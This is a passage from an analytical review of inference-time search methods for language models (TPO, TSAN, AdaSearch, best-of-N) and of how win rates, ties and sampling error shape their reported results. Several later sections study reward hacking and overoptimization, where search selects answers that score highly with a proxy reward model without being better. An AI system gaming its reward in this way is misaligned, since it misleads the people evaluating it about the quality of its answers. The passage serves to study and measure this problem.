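- **XSTest** looks for models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether each answer is a refusal.
- **MATH-500** consists of mathematics problems, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.
- **The HH-RLHF column** isn't a win rate. It gives the average score from a reward model called FsfairX, which was also the selector in every TPO run except the one with the Tülu selector.

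With two rounds of TPO, the SFT model scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, XSTest and MATH-500. On AlpacaEval 2 it had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled one, which suggests that its lead came from longer answers.

On HH-RLHF, the run with the Tülu selector is the fairer test because a different reward model, FsfairX, graded the answers. That run scored 0.1, against −0.5 for Instruct. Oddly, the average score was lower, at −0.6, when FsfairX both selected and graded the answers. A much larger search, with five rounds and 120 answers per prompt, put the SFT model ahead of Instruct on every measure, though its lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was small (37.8% to 36.9%).

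With TPO, two smaller models also scored higher on Arena-Hard than Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct does on the official leaderboard. The SFT model scored 70.5%, and Mistral-Small, which is one eighteenth the size of the 405B model, scored 72.2%. The larger model here is a specific, aligned release, but it was not compared directly with the smaller ones. Each score comes from comparisons with the same GPT-4 baseline.

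Mistral-Small kept its lead over the 70B Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when both used TPO. Part of that lead did not come from search, because Mistral-Small was already ahead on AlpacaEval 2 without it. In mathematics, TPO raised Mistral-Small's score to 62.2%, which was still below the larger model's 66.4% without TPO.

Rewriting answers seems to use samples more efficiently than drawing more of them. In a separate test with GPT-4 as the judge, TPO's fifteen answers beat best-of-30 on 65.2% of prompts and best-of-60 on 57.5%. Comparing the methods by number of answers somewhat overstates TPO's efficiency, because its critiques and suggestions also use tokens.

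Li and colleagues estimate that TPO needs 9.3 petaFLOPs, or 9.3 quadrillion arithmetic operations, per query. Training a DPO version of the 70B model took about 72,840 petaFLOPs. They present the search's computation as negligible, but every query requires it again. After roughly 7,800 queries, the search has used more computation than the training did.

### TSAN and a rerun of TPO

TPO revises one leading answer at a time, so it can miss a good point in the second-best answer. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an improvement of the same name, TSAN, which tries to combine several answers. The reward model picks the four best answers, and the language model analyzes their strengths and weaknesses in writing and merges them into a new one. It then criticizes the merged answer and writes four revisions. After three to five rounds, the reward model picks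 the final answer. TSAN is named after attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh different parts of a text, but it does its weighing in written prose.

Mo and colleagues state in their summary that TSAN lets the 70B SFT model outperform Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but their detailed results are mixed. After three rounds, the SFT model was ahead on four of seven measures: a newer version of Arena-Hard (8.4 to 6.8), XSTest (78.8 to 69.2), MATH-500 (28.2 to 24.0) and the reward score on BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts. Instruct was ahead on both AlpacaEval 2 measures and on HH-RLHF reward. The SFT model already beat Instruct on XSTest without any search, scoring 75.2, so TSAN was not needed for that win.

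They also reran TPO, which again improved the SFT model considerably. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 3.01% to 17.95%, and its MATH-500 score rose from 22% to 32%. In the original experiments, TPO had put the SFT model more than ten points ahead of Instruct on Arena-Hard, but on the newer version of that benchmark the model with TPO was slightly behind, with 6.0 against 6.8.

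The two papers report very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct solved 66.4% of MATH-500 in Li and colleagues' tests and 24.0% in those of Mo and colleagues, who had compressed the 70B models to about 4 bits per parameter to save memory. Compression probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Mistral-Small, which Mo and colleagues don't list as compressed, scored 57.6% in the first paper and 27.6% in the second. The prompts or the limits on answer length may also have differed. Whatever the cause, it is unsafe to judge which model is better by comparing a small model's score from one paper with a large model's score from the other.

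Mo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's newer gpt-oss models, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both went through the same evaluation, so comparing them tests more directly whether search can make up for size.

| System | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard 2 | HH-RLHF reward | BeaverTails reward | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
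| 20B | 61.6 | 70.27 | 72.5 | 1.63 | −7.45 | 84.5 | 96.0 |
| 20B + TSAN | 67.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 1.68 | −5.98 | 86.3 | 97.6 |
| 120B | 67.7 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 2.52 | −6.54 | 85.0 | 96.4 |
| 120B + TSAN | 72.6 | 78.9 | 87.4 | 2.57 | −5.57 | 88.9 | 96.4 |

With TSAN, the 20B model roughly caught up with the 120B model, finishing ahead on four measures and behind on three. Its lead was only 0.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and six problems out of 500 on MATH-500. On HH-RLHF, the dataset used in the AdaSearch comparison, TSAN barely changed the 20B model's score, which remained well behind. When the 120B model also used TSAN, it was ahead on every measure except MATH-500.

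### Models with 8 billion parameters

The TPO and TSAN results above come from models much larger than those in the AdaSearch experiments. When Li and colleagues tried TPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its reward scores fell as the rounds went on. They conclude that a model has to follow instructions fairly well before it can use criticism. AdaSearch requires less of the model, which only has to keep writing while the selector judges the output.

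TSAN did better with the same 8B model, whose reward score rose over the first few rounds. Mo and colleagues think comparing several concrete answers is easier for a weak model than acting on an abstract critique. Their evidence is a reward score, though, and the search used a reward model to choose answers.

*Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time* reports an AlpacaEval 2 result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly older model. Its method repeatedly learns to estimate how promising a partial answer is and uses the estimates to guide the search. This raised the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4's answers from 30.71% to 43.80%. That is above the 36.9% that Li and colleagues recorded for the 70B Instruct model, but this is again a comparison across papers, with the same problems. The 8B model was measured directly against GPT-4, and its win rate stayed below 50%.

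### Small models that steer large ones

A line of work from 2024 sounds similar but reverses the roles. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, had a large model write the text while two small models decided which drafts to keep. One of the small models had had preference tuning, and the other was the same model before that tuning. The score of a text $y$ for a prompt $x$ is of the kind that Ding and colleagues later used in their tree search:

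$$\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)$$

A passage scores about 1.1 if the tuned small model is three times as likely as the untuned one to write it, and zero if both are equally likely to write it. The score therefore measures only how tuning changed the model's likelihood of writing the passage.

The search is a form of beam search. In the simpler experiments, it kept four partial answers at a time, and the large model wrote four five-token continuations of each. The method needs only the large model's text output, so it also works with models available only through an API.

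On AlpacaEval 2, guidance from a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models' own answers won only about 10% of the time. A model that writes poor answers can therefore still be useful for selecting among a much better model's outputs, which makes it more plausible that AdaSearch's very small reward model could help models over twenty times its size.

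Zhou and colleagues also steered Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a pair of GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters each. In summarization, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the larger models directly. The test was somewhat idealized because the reward model that graded the summaries had also produced the preference data used to train the small models.

None of this shows a small model beating a large one, because every answer draws on the large model's knowledge and fluency. The small models only supply a preference among the large model's drafts.

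### Mathematics

Liu et al. (2025) report the most lopsided wins in *Can 1b LLM Surpass 405b LLM?*. With search, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. A 3-billion-parameter model also beat the 405B model on both MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of competition problems from 2024, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on both. A 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Liu et al. adapted the search to the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem to get these results.

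A mathematics score supports a stronger conclusion than a win rate on harmlessness does, because the correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on the opponent or on a judge's taste in style. Mistakes by the selector during the search, such as favoring impressive-looking nonsense, lower the small system's accuracy. But the conclusion is also narrower, since solving competition problems is weak evidence of whether a model is helpful or harmless.

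Snell et al. (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, gave a small model and one 14 times larger the same amount of computation. With search, the small model could outperform the larger one on math problems where it already had a reasonable chance of success.

Liu et al. report that their small models were more efficient as well as more accurate. *Kinetics* argues that the usual measure of efficiency, a count of arithmetic operations, leaves out the constant movement of data in and out of memory when a model generates many long attempts. When memory access was included, tests on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters indicated that earlier work had significantly overestimated small models. Extra computation at inference was more effective in models above about 14 billion parameters. All the small models in the AdaSearch comparison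 were below that size.

Quamar and colleagues also tested AdaSearch on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They could have checked the answers, but again reported how often GPT-4.1 preferred one response to another. They instructed GPT-4.1 to rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, to strongly prefer the longer and more detailed response if both were correct, and to choose one even if both were wrong.

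In mathematics, AdaSearch was compared with each model's own ordinary answers, using a specialized mathematics model with 7 billion parameters as the selector. AdaSearch won 89.67% of comparisons for the Tülu SFT model, but only 42.11% for DeepSeek 7B, 39.89% for Llama 2 7B and 19.11% for Pythia 6.9B. For those three models, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers written without search. Quamar and colleagues suspect that reward models are still poor at scoring long chains of reasoning. They report no mathematics comparison with Llama 405B.

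## What does a win rate measure, and how precisely?

A win rate estimates the probability that the judge will pick the tested system over the baseline on a randomly chosen prompt. With $y$ for the system's answer and $z$ for the baseline's, Sriraman and Block define it as

$$P(y \text{ beats } z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(y \text{ ties with } z)$$

Changing the prompts, the baseline or the judge can change this probability even if the tested system stays the same.

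Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a theoretical reason for using win rates to evaluate a model when the only evidence is which of two answers people preferred. They argue that a measure should rise with an answer's chance of winning and should weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates, and variants that rescale the preference probabilities before averaging them, meet both conditions. Average reward is equivalent to one of these variants if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but real preferences may not follow this pattern.

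The proof applies to evaluators who have only pairwise choices. Someone who can read the answers and count the dangerous ones has additional evidence that a win rate leaves out.

### Counting ties

Suppose a system wins on 30 of 100 prompts, loses on 10 and ties on 60. Its win rate depends on what the evaluators do with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as half a win | (30 + 30) / 100 | 60% |
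| Make the judge choose, and it chooses at random | (30 + about 30) / 100 | about 60% |
| Drop them | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| Count them as wins | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Count them as wins for neither side | 30 / 100 | 30% |

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, uses the last of these conventions. Medical researchers face the same choice when they pair treated patients with untreated ones and compare their outcomes. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) describes two other summaries from medicine. The win ratio is wins divided by losses, which is 3 in this example. The net benefit is wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs, which is 20%. A reader who knows the wins, losses and ties separately can calculate any of these figures.

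Quamar and colleagues treat ties in three different ways in one paper. Their formal definition counts only strict wins, so a tie counts as a loss. In the main experiments, they don't allow GPT-4.1 to declare a tie. In their test of decay rates, they report "win-tie" percentages, which count ties as wins. The system reached 96% on that measure with the best decay rate, so this figure can't be compared with the win rates of around 77% in the main experiments on HH-RLHF.

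Ties are common when judges can declare them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three collections of contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Users called 30% to 40% of the contests a tie. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but the gap in strength between the two models made little difference. When ties count as half a win, a test set full of easy prompts will therefore tend to pull win rates toward 50%, even if one model is much better.

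### Small wins and large losses

A win counts the same whether the better answer is slightly better or vastly better. Quamar and colleagues report both win rates and average reward scores for DeepSeek 7B on HarmfulQA:

| Method | Average reward | Win rate over the vanilla model |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 0.18 | – |
| Best-of-30 | 0.21 | 78.00% |
| AdaSearch, uniform schedule | 0.20 | 86.67% |
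| AdaSearch, growing schedules | 0.22 | 83.67% |
| AdaSearch, decaying schedules | 0.23 | 86.89% |

With decaying schedules, which give later blocks fewer candidates, the win rate was 87% but average reward rose by only 0.05. When the same model wrote positive movie reviews, its average reward rose from 0.44 to 0.99, but its win rate was only slightly higher, at 88.73%. The two tasks use different reward models, so the scales may not match exactly, but the win rates don't show how much the gains in reward differed.

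The two measures also rank the methods differently. The uniform schedule has a lower average reward than best-of-30 but a much higher win rate. This is possible because the selector supplies the rewards and GPT-4.1 picks the winners. It could also happen with a single scorer, since many small improvements and a few bad failures can produce a high win rate and a low average.

A win rate also says nothing about how good or bad the answers are in absolute terms. A system can win 70% of the time and still give more dangerous answers than its opponent. Suppose 100 prompts all ask for help with something harmful:

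| Prompts | Small system | Baseline | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Refuses and suggests a safe alternative | Refuses curtly | Small system |
| 24 | Refuses curtly | Refuses and suggests a safe alternative | Baseline |
| 6 | Gives usable instructions | Refuses curtly | Baseline |

A small system could win 70% of the contests even if it gave dangerous help six times and the baseline never did, because a win rate penalizes dangerous help no more than a curt refusal. Nothing in the AdaSearch results indicates that this happened, but a 70% win rate can't rule it out.

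Some judging formats keep more of this information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a prompt with five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a format that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". The five-verdict format would have distinguished the six dangerous answers from the 24 curt refusals.

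The choice of measure can change which search method looks best in theory. Earlier theoretical work found best-of-N suboptimal when judged by the expected true reward of its answers. Sriraman and Block judged it by win rate and proved that it is optimal if N is well chosen. They also showed that a reward model can correctly rank nearly all pairs of typical answers and still lead to a large loss in expected reward. A rare mistake barely affects the win rate, but it can greatly reduce the expected reward if the chosen answer is bad enough.

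### When the judge has to choose

Suppose the two answers are equally harmless on a share $f$ of the prompts, and a judge who isn't allowed to declare a tie picks one at random. If the tested system wins a share $w$ of the remaining contests, its observed win rate is

$$\frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,w$$

Pythia's ordinary answers won about 41% of their contests with Llama 405B. If there were no ties, Pythia would be only moderately worse. But the win rate would also be 41% if the two models were equally harmless on 70% of prompts ($f = 0.7$) and Llama 405B won four out of five of the rest ($w = 0.2$). The win rate alone can't distinguish a small general gap from a large one on a minority of prompts.

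High win rates are more informative, because choosing at random in ties pulls the result toward 50%. If a fraction $f$ of the pairs are ties, even a system that wins all the others has a win rate of only $1 - f/2$. Mistral-7B's win rate with AdaSearch was 73.77%, so at most 52% of the pairs were ties. For the DPO-tuned Llama, with 84.77%, the limit is 30%.

These limits hold only if the judge breaks ties at random. Suppose 90% of the pairs are equally harmless, but the judge favors the small system's tone and picks it in 76% of them. If the two systems are evenly matched on the other 10%, the win rate is still about 73%. GPT-4.1 praised the warmer tone of the winning pep talk, so it could plausibly break ties this way.

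In some safety tests, most pairs of answers would tie. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed 141 answers from four recent models to AILuminate safety benchmark prompts, and judges rated 94% of the answers safe. Against a baseline with that safety rate, even a perfectly safe system would win only 53% of contests if the judge compared only safety and broke ties at random. A win rate above 70% would have to come from finer differences in safety or from the judge's other preferences. The models in the AdaSearch experiments are older, so their answers may have differed in safety more often.

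There is evidence that judges choose fairly consistently even when two answers are close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times, with the order shuffled. The two sets of answers had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Random choices would have split the verdicts almost evenly, but on average only 13.6% went against the judge's own majority. In nearly a third of cases, the judge picked the same answer all 50 times, though the verdicts on a few pairs were close to evenly split.

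Consistent choices between similar answers can reflect real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, because it used only about 20 distinct scores. When it compared the answers directly, it declared a tie in 3.9% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties. Its direct choices agreed with a reference measure in 78.5% of the pairs where the scores were equal but the reference measure favored one answer.

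A judge may rarely declare a tie even when it can. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) still gives its judges a "no preference" option, because both answers may be equally right or equally wrong and forcing a choice would add noise. In harmlessness comparisons, that option would at least show how often the judge found no difference between the answers.

### Sampling error

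Another set of 300 prompts would have given a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random sample from all the questions that the evaluators could have asked. The standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies from sample to sample, is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ the number of prompts. For Mistral-7B's 73.77% on 300 prompts, this is 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 69% to 79%. Near 50%, the margin is slightly larger, at 5.7 points.

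All eight AdaSearch win rates against Llama 405B are clearly above 50% by this standard. Some smaller differences are not reliable. Without search, Qwen and DeepSeek were both within two points of 50%, so either could be better or worse than Llama 405B on prompts like these. Best-of-30 seemed to lower Mistral-7B's win rate by about two points, which is also well within the margin of error.

The three reshuffles in the AdaSearch evaluation help average out any preference the judge has for the first or second position. The sample size is still 300 prompts, not 900, because a set of prompts that happens to favor one system will favor it in every repetition. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same criticism of evaluations that measure uncertainty by running a model several times on the same questions.

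Either the reshuffling almost never changed the tally, or the 56 win rates that Quamar and colleagues list for individual schedules on HH-RLHF come from single passes. Of these, 51 are multiples of a third of a percentage point. A single pass through 300 prompts produces such multiples, while an average of three passes would usually fall between them.

Generating more answers to the same prompts would reduce the error somewhat, because it averages out the randomness in each answer. In an example where the questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and that no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

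The formula also leaves out the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology, mainly because different judges gave different ratings. If the same were true of AdaSearch, the margin of 5 points would grow to between 11 and 17 points. All eight small systems would still be above 50%, but their order would mean very little. Yagubyan found that setting the judge's temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent but not fully so, and doing this can't show what another judge would have chosen.

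### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

Comparing two small systems with each other requires a different calculation. Suppose methods A and B each face the same baseline answers on 300 prompts. Both win on 220 prompts and both lose on 50. Only A wins on 24, and only B wins on 6. A's win rate is 81.3% and B's is 75.3%.

If an analyst treats these as two separate samples, the margin of error on the six-point gap is 6.6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. A paired test takes into account that both methods were given the same prompts. It excludes the 270 prompts where the methods had the same result. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 on the other 30 would be about 1 in 700.

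Pairing helps because some prompts are easy for both methods and others are hard for both. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired test gives a statistically significant result. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's measurements all come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so the gain may be different when a judge compares harmlessness.

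A paired test requires the result for each prompt, which readers can't recover from published percentages. An unpaired test on 300 prompts needs a gap of six or seven points to show a difference. On HH-RLHF, the decaying schedules' lead over the uniform schedule was smaller than that for every model, so the percentages alone don't establish an advantage for any single model. The decaying schedules were ahead for six of the eight models, which is modest evidence in their favor.

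### Many models and schedules

Quamar and colleagues tested seven schedules on each model and printed the highest win rate in bold. If all seven were equally good and had independent errors of about 2.4 points each, the highest win rate would overstate that schedule's true rate by 3.2 points on average. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because the schedules were tested on the same prompts and so share some of their errors. For the DPO-tuned Llama, a growing schedule scored highest at 74.67%, two prompts ahead of the main decaying schedule at 74.00%.

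The quadratic schedule differs from the main one only in moving four candidates from the first block to the second, so running both is almost a repeat of the same experiment. Yet their win rates on HH-RLHF differed by up to 4 points, nearly as much as the largest advantage of decaying schedules over the uniform one. On HarmfulQA, Qwen scored 95.34% with the main schedule and 83.61% with the quadratic one. Neither the small change in schedule nor sampling error is likely to explain a gap of nearly 12 points, so something else in the evaluation must have varied.

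Rankings involve even more comparisons. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still find about two significant differences. Statisticians therefore correct for the number of pairs by requiring stronger evidence for each one. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied such a correction to a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and three of the eight gaps between neighbors were no longer significant.

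The results against Llama 405B still hold after this correction. Allowing for eight tests widens the margin of error from about 5 points to 7, and the lowest of the eight AdaSearch win rates is more than 20 points above 50%.

### Sharing the random numbers

Win rates also depend on which outcomes the evaluators pair up. Even and Josse show that different pairings of the same patients can lead to opposite recommendations. In a simple case, three types of patient would score 1, 2 and 3 without a treatment, and 4, 1.5 and 2.5 with it. The treatment helps only the first type, so it wins one of three comparisons when doctors compare patients of the same type, but six of nine when they compare every treated patient with every untreated one.

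Evaluations of language models avoid most of this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt, but the answers still depend on random draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when both models use the same random numbers. Two identical models then always give identical answers, so they always tie. With separate random numbers, one of them would sometimes win by luck. Sharing the numbers changes which answers are compared with each other, but not how often a model gives each answer.

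Suppose one model gives a good answer to a prompt 40% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, and both otherwise give the same bad answer. With separate random numbers, the first model wins 20% of the contests (0.4 × 0.5) and the second wins 30% (0.5 × 0.6). With shared random numbers, the second model succeeds whenever the first does, so it wins 10% of the contests, the first wins none, and the rest are ties. The second model leads by ten points either way, but sharing random numbers lowers both win rates.

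This can change a ranking of three or more models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, in which a tie counts as a win for neither side:

| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Average win rate, separate numbers | Average win rate, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

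Model A comes last with separate random numbers and first with shared ones. The reversal depends on how ties count. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is about 50.4%, C's is 50.0% and B's is 49.6% under both procedures, because sharing the numbers doesn't change any model's lead over another when answers can only be good or bad. With more levels of quality, the pairing can matter even without ties, as in the example of the three types of patient.

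Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran an experiment with six Llama models: three of different sizes and three compressed copies of the largest, an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model. Each model answered 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users ten times, and GPT-4o picked the winners or declared ties. When the models used separate random numbers to generate answers, the 8B model and its 8-bit copy shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. When they used shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the 8B model alone ranked first. Ties between these two models rose by 24%. The order of the other four models didn't change.

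Sharing random numbers between two models matters most when they are very similar and has almost no effect when they are very different. The current method also requires both models to use the same token vocabulary. Sharing random numbers would probably change little in a contest between a 7-billion-parameter model and Llama 405B, but it could help more in comparisons between similar models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. On tests with known correct answers, it leaves the expected difference between two models unchanged and can reduce the number of samples needed to measure that difference by up to 75%.

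## Does the search improve the answer or only the score it selects by?

Search raises the selector's score almost by definition, because it keeps the highest-scoring candidate. That candidate may be good, or its score may be too high. A larger search finds more good candidates and more overrated ones.

In the mildest case, the selector's score equals the answer's true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow a bell curve, the part of any gain in score that reflects real quality is, on average,

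$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If quality and scoring error vary equally across candidates, half the gain in score is a gain in quality. More candidates still improve the answer, but by less than the score rises. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

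Quality can fall when the selector's errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose 1% of the small model's answers have flaws that make the selector score them above everything else. Best-of-4 returns one of these answers 4% of the time, best-of-30 26% and best-of-300 95%. The selector's score rises as the number of samples grows, while true quality may improve at first and then collapse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the stretch where a higher score means strictly lower quality. Reward hacking, as used here, also covers gains in score that leave quality unchanged.

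### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used the proxies to select answers in best-of-N and graded the selected answers with the gold model.

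The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast overoptimization reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

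The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-N, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so quality declines slowly as N increases past the peak. If quality peaked at 30 candidates, it would take about 45,000 candidates to lose the whole gain.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Search helped a 6-billion-parameter answer model less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Small models may therefore have more to gain from search without being more prone to overoptimization.

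AdaSearch's selector is within the size range of these proxies. Adding the best-of-N bounds for its four blocks gives an upper bound of 8.7 on the KL divergence, against 2.4 for best-of-30. On the curve above, a difference that large could take the gain from its peak to almost nothing. The comparison is loose, because the actual divergence may be lower than 8.7 and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. Still, finding that best-of-30 is harmless doesn't guarantee that blockwise search with the same number of tokens is harmless too.

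The available evidence shows no collapse in answer quality with more search. Quamar and colleagues found that AdaSearch's advantage over the vanilla model grew with the search budget. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a separate language model can easily predict the text. For DeepSeek 7B on HarmfulQA, perplexity fell from 37.8 for ordinary answers to 10.7 with AdaSearch. It should have risen if the search were picking gibberish that the selector scored highly. But stock phrases would also lower perplexity, so this test can't rule out bland answers that merely sound safe.

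### Choosing where to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the "hacking threshold" as the search setting beyond which true reward falls while the selector's score and the KL divergence keep rising. In their account, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as the search gets stronger.

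They also state a theorem that, for best-of-N and some related methods, true reward has at most one turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the selector's scores and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 10% of the time with one candidate, 28% with seven, 5% with fifty and 63% with a thousand, so the success rate has two turning points. The claim does hold for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once as the selector's score rises, which may be a reasonable assumption in practice.

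Khalaf and colleagues propose ways to search less aggressively. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, weighting each by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates for each answer. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to find the setting where more search stops helping.

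One test used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Each of the 800 prompts had 12,600 candidate answers. In some runs, true reward peaked and then fell as the search got stronger, and tuning the search strength recovered the peak. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no search.

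These remedies are limited because they require true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a more expensive reward model could supply them. But if a search is tuned on GPT-4.1's verdicts, its win rate as judged by GPT-4.1 is not an independent test.

### What the theory guarantees

The win-rate theory of Sriraman and Block starts from the selector's pairwise error, $\varepsilon$. This is roughly how often the selector and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. They compare best-of-N's win rate with that of some better model, and show that, up to a constant factor, it falls short by no more than

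$$N \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon) + \text{a coverage term}$$

The coverage term shrinks as N grows, because more samples make it easier to find answers like the better model's. The other term, which measures reward hacking, grows with N. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, so disagreements that affect 1% of ordinary comparisons could affect up to 30% with thirty candidates.

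A well-chosen N balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method limited to sampling and scoring can do much better in the worst case. But the guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. With a pairwise error of 5% and thirty candidates, $N\varepsilon$ is 1.5, so the bound allows a loss of 150 percentage points, when the largest possible loss is 100.

They also propose a variant that picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the candidates. With 300 candidates and $M = 30$, it would return one of the ten highest-scoring answers. Drawing 3,000 candidates with the same $M$ would locate the cutoff more accurately without favoring more extreme scores, so the hacking term depends on $M$ and no longer grows with the number of samples, $N$.

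These results use the small model's own ordinary answers as the baseline. To cover an outside baseline such as Llama 405B, Sriraman and Block assume that the outside model is at most L times as likely as the small model to write any given answer. The hacking term is then multiplied by L.

For long answers, L can be very large. If the outside model is just 10% likelier than the small one to write each token of a 128-token answer, it is about 200,000 times likelier to write the whole answer. The AdaSearch settings probably break the assumption. The small models draw from at most 40 tokens at each step, so they can never write an answer that contains a token outside that set. If Llama 405B can write one such answer, no finite L exists. Sriraman and Block leave open how far the assumption is necessary. Without it, their theorem guarantees nothing about the comparison with Llama 405B, though this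 isn't evidence that the small systems won by reward hacking.

### How independent is the judge?

Without a guarantee, evaluators need a judge that doesn't repeat the selector's mistakes. How much a win proves depends on what the two have in common:

| Judge | Example | Errors that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The selector itself | The TPO runs in which FsfairX both chose and graded the answers | All of the selector's errors |
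| Another model trained on the same preferences | A second reward model trained on HH-RLHF | Errors in the shared labels |
| A separately trained model | GPT-4.1 in the AdaSearch experiments | Biases that both models happen to have |
| People | No such test in the AdaSearch paper | Biases that the selector learned from people |

Reward models trained on human preferences can still disagree considerably. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, generated ten answers to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with three public reward models. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40% of pairs and chose the same best answer on only 20% of prompts (random choices would match on 10%). UltraRM and Skywork-Llama disagreed on 31% of pairs and chose the same best answer on 36% of prompts. Grading with a different reward model is therefore a real test, though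 a weaker one than asking people.

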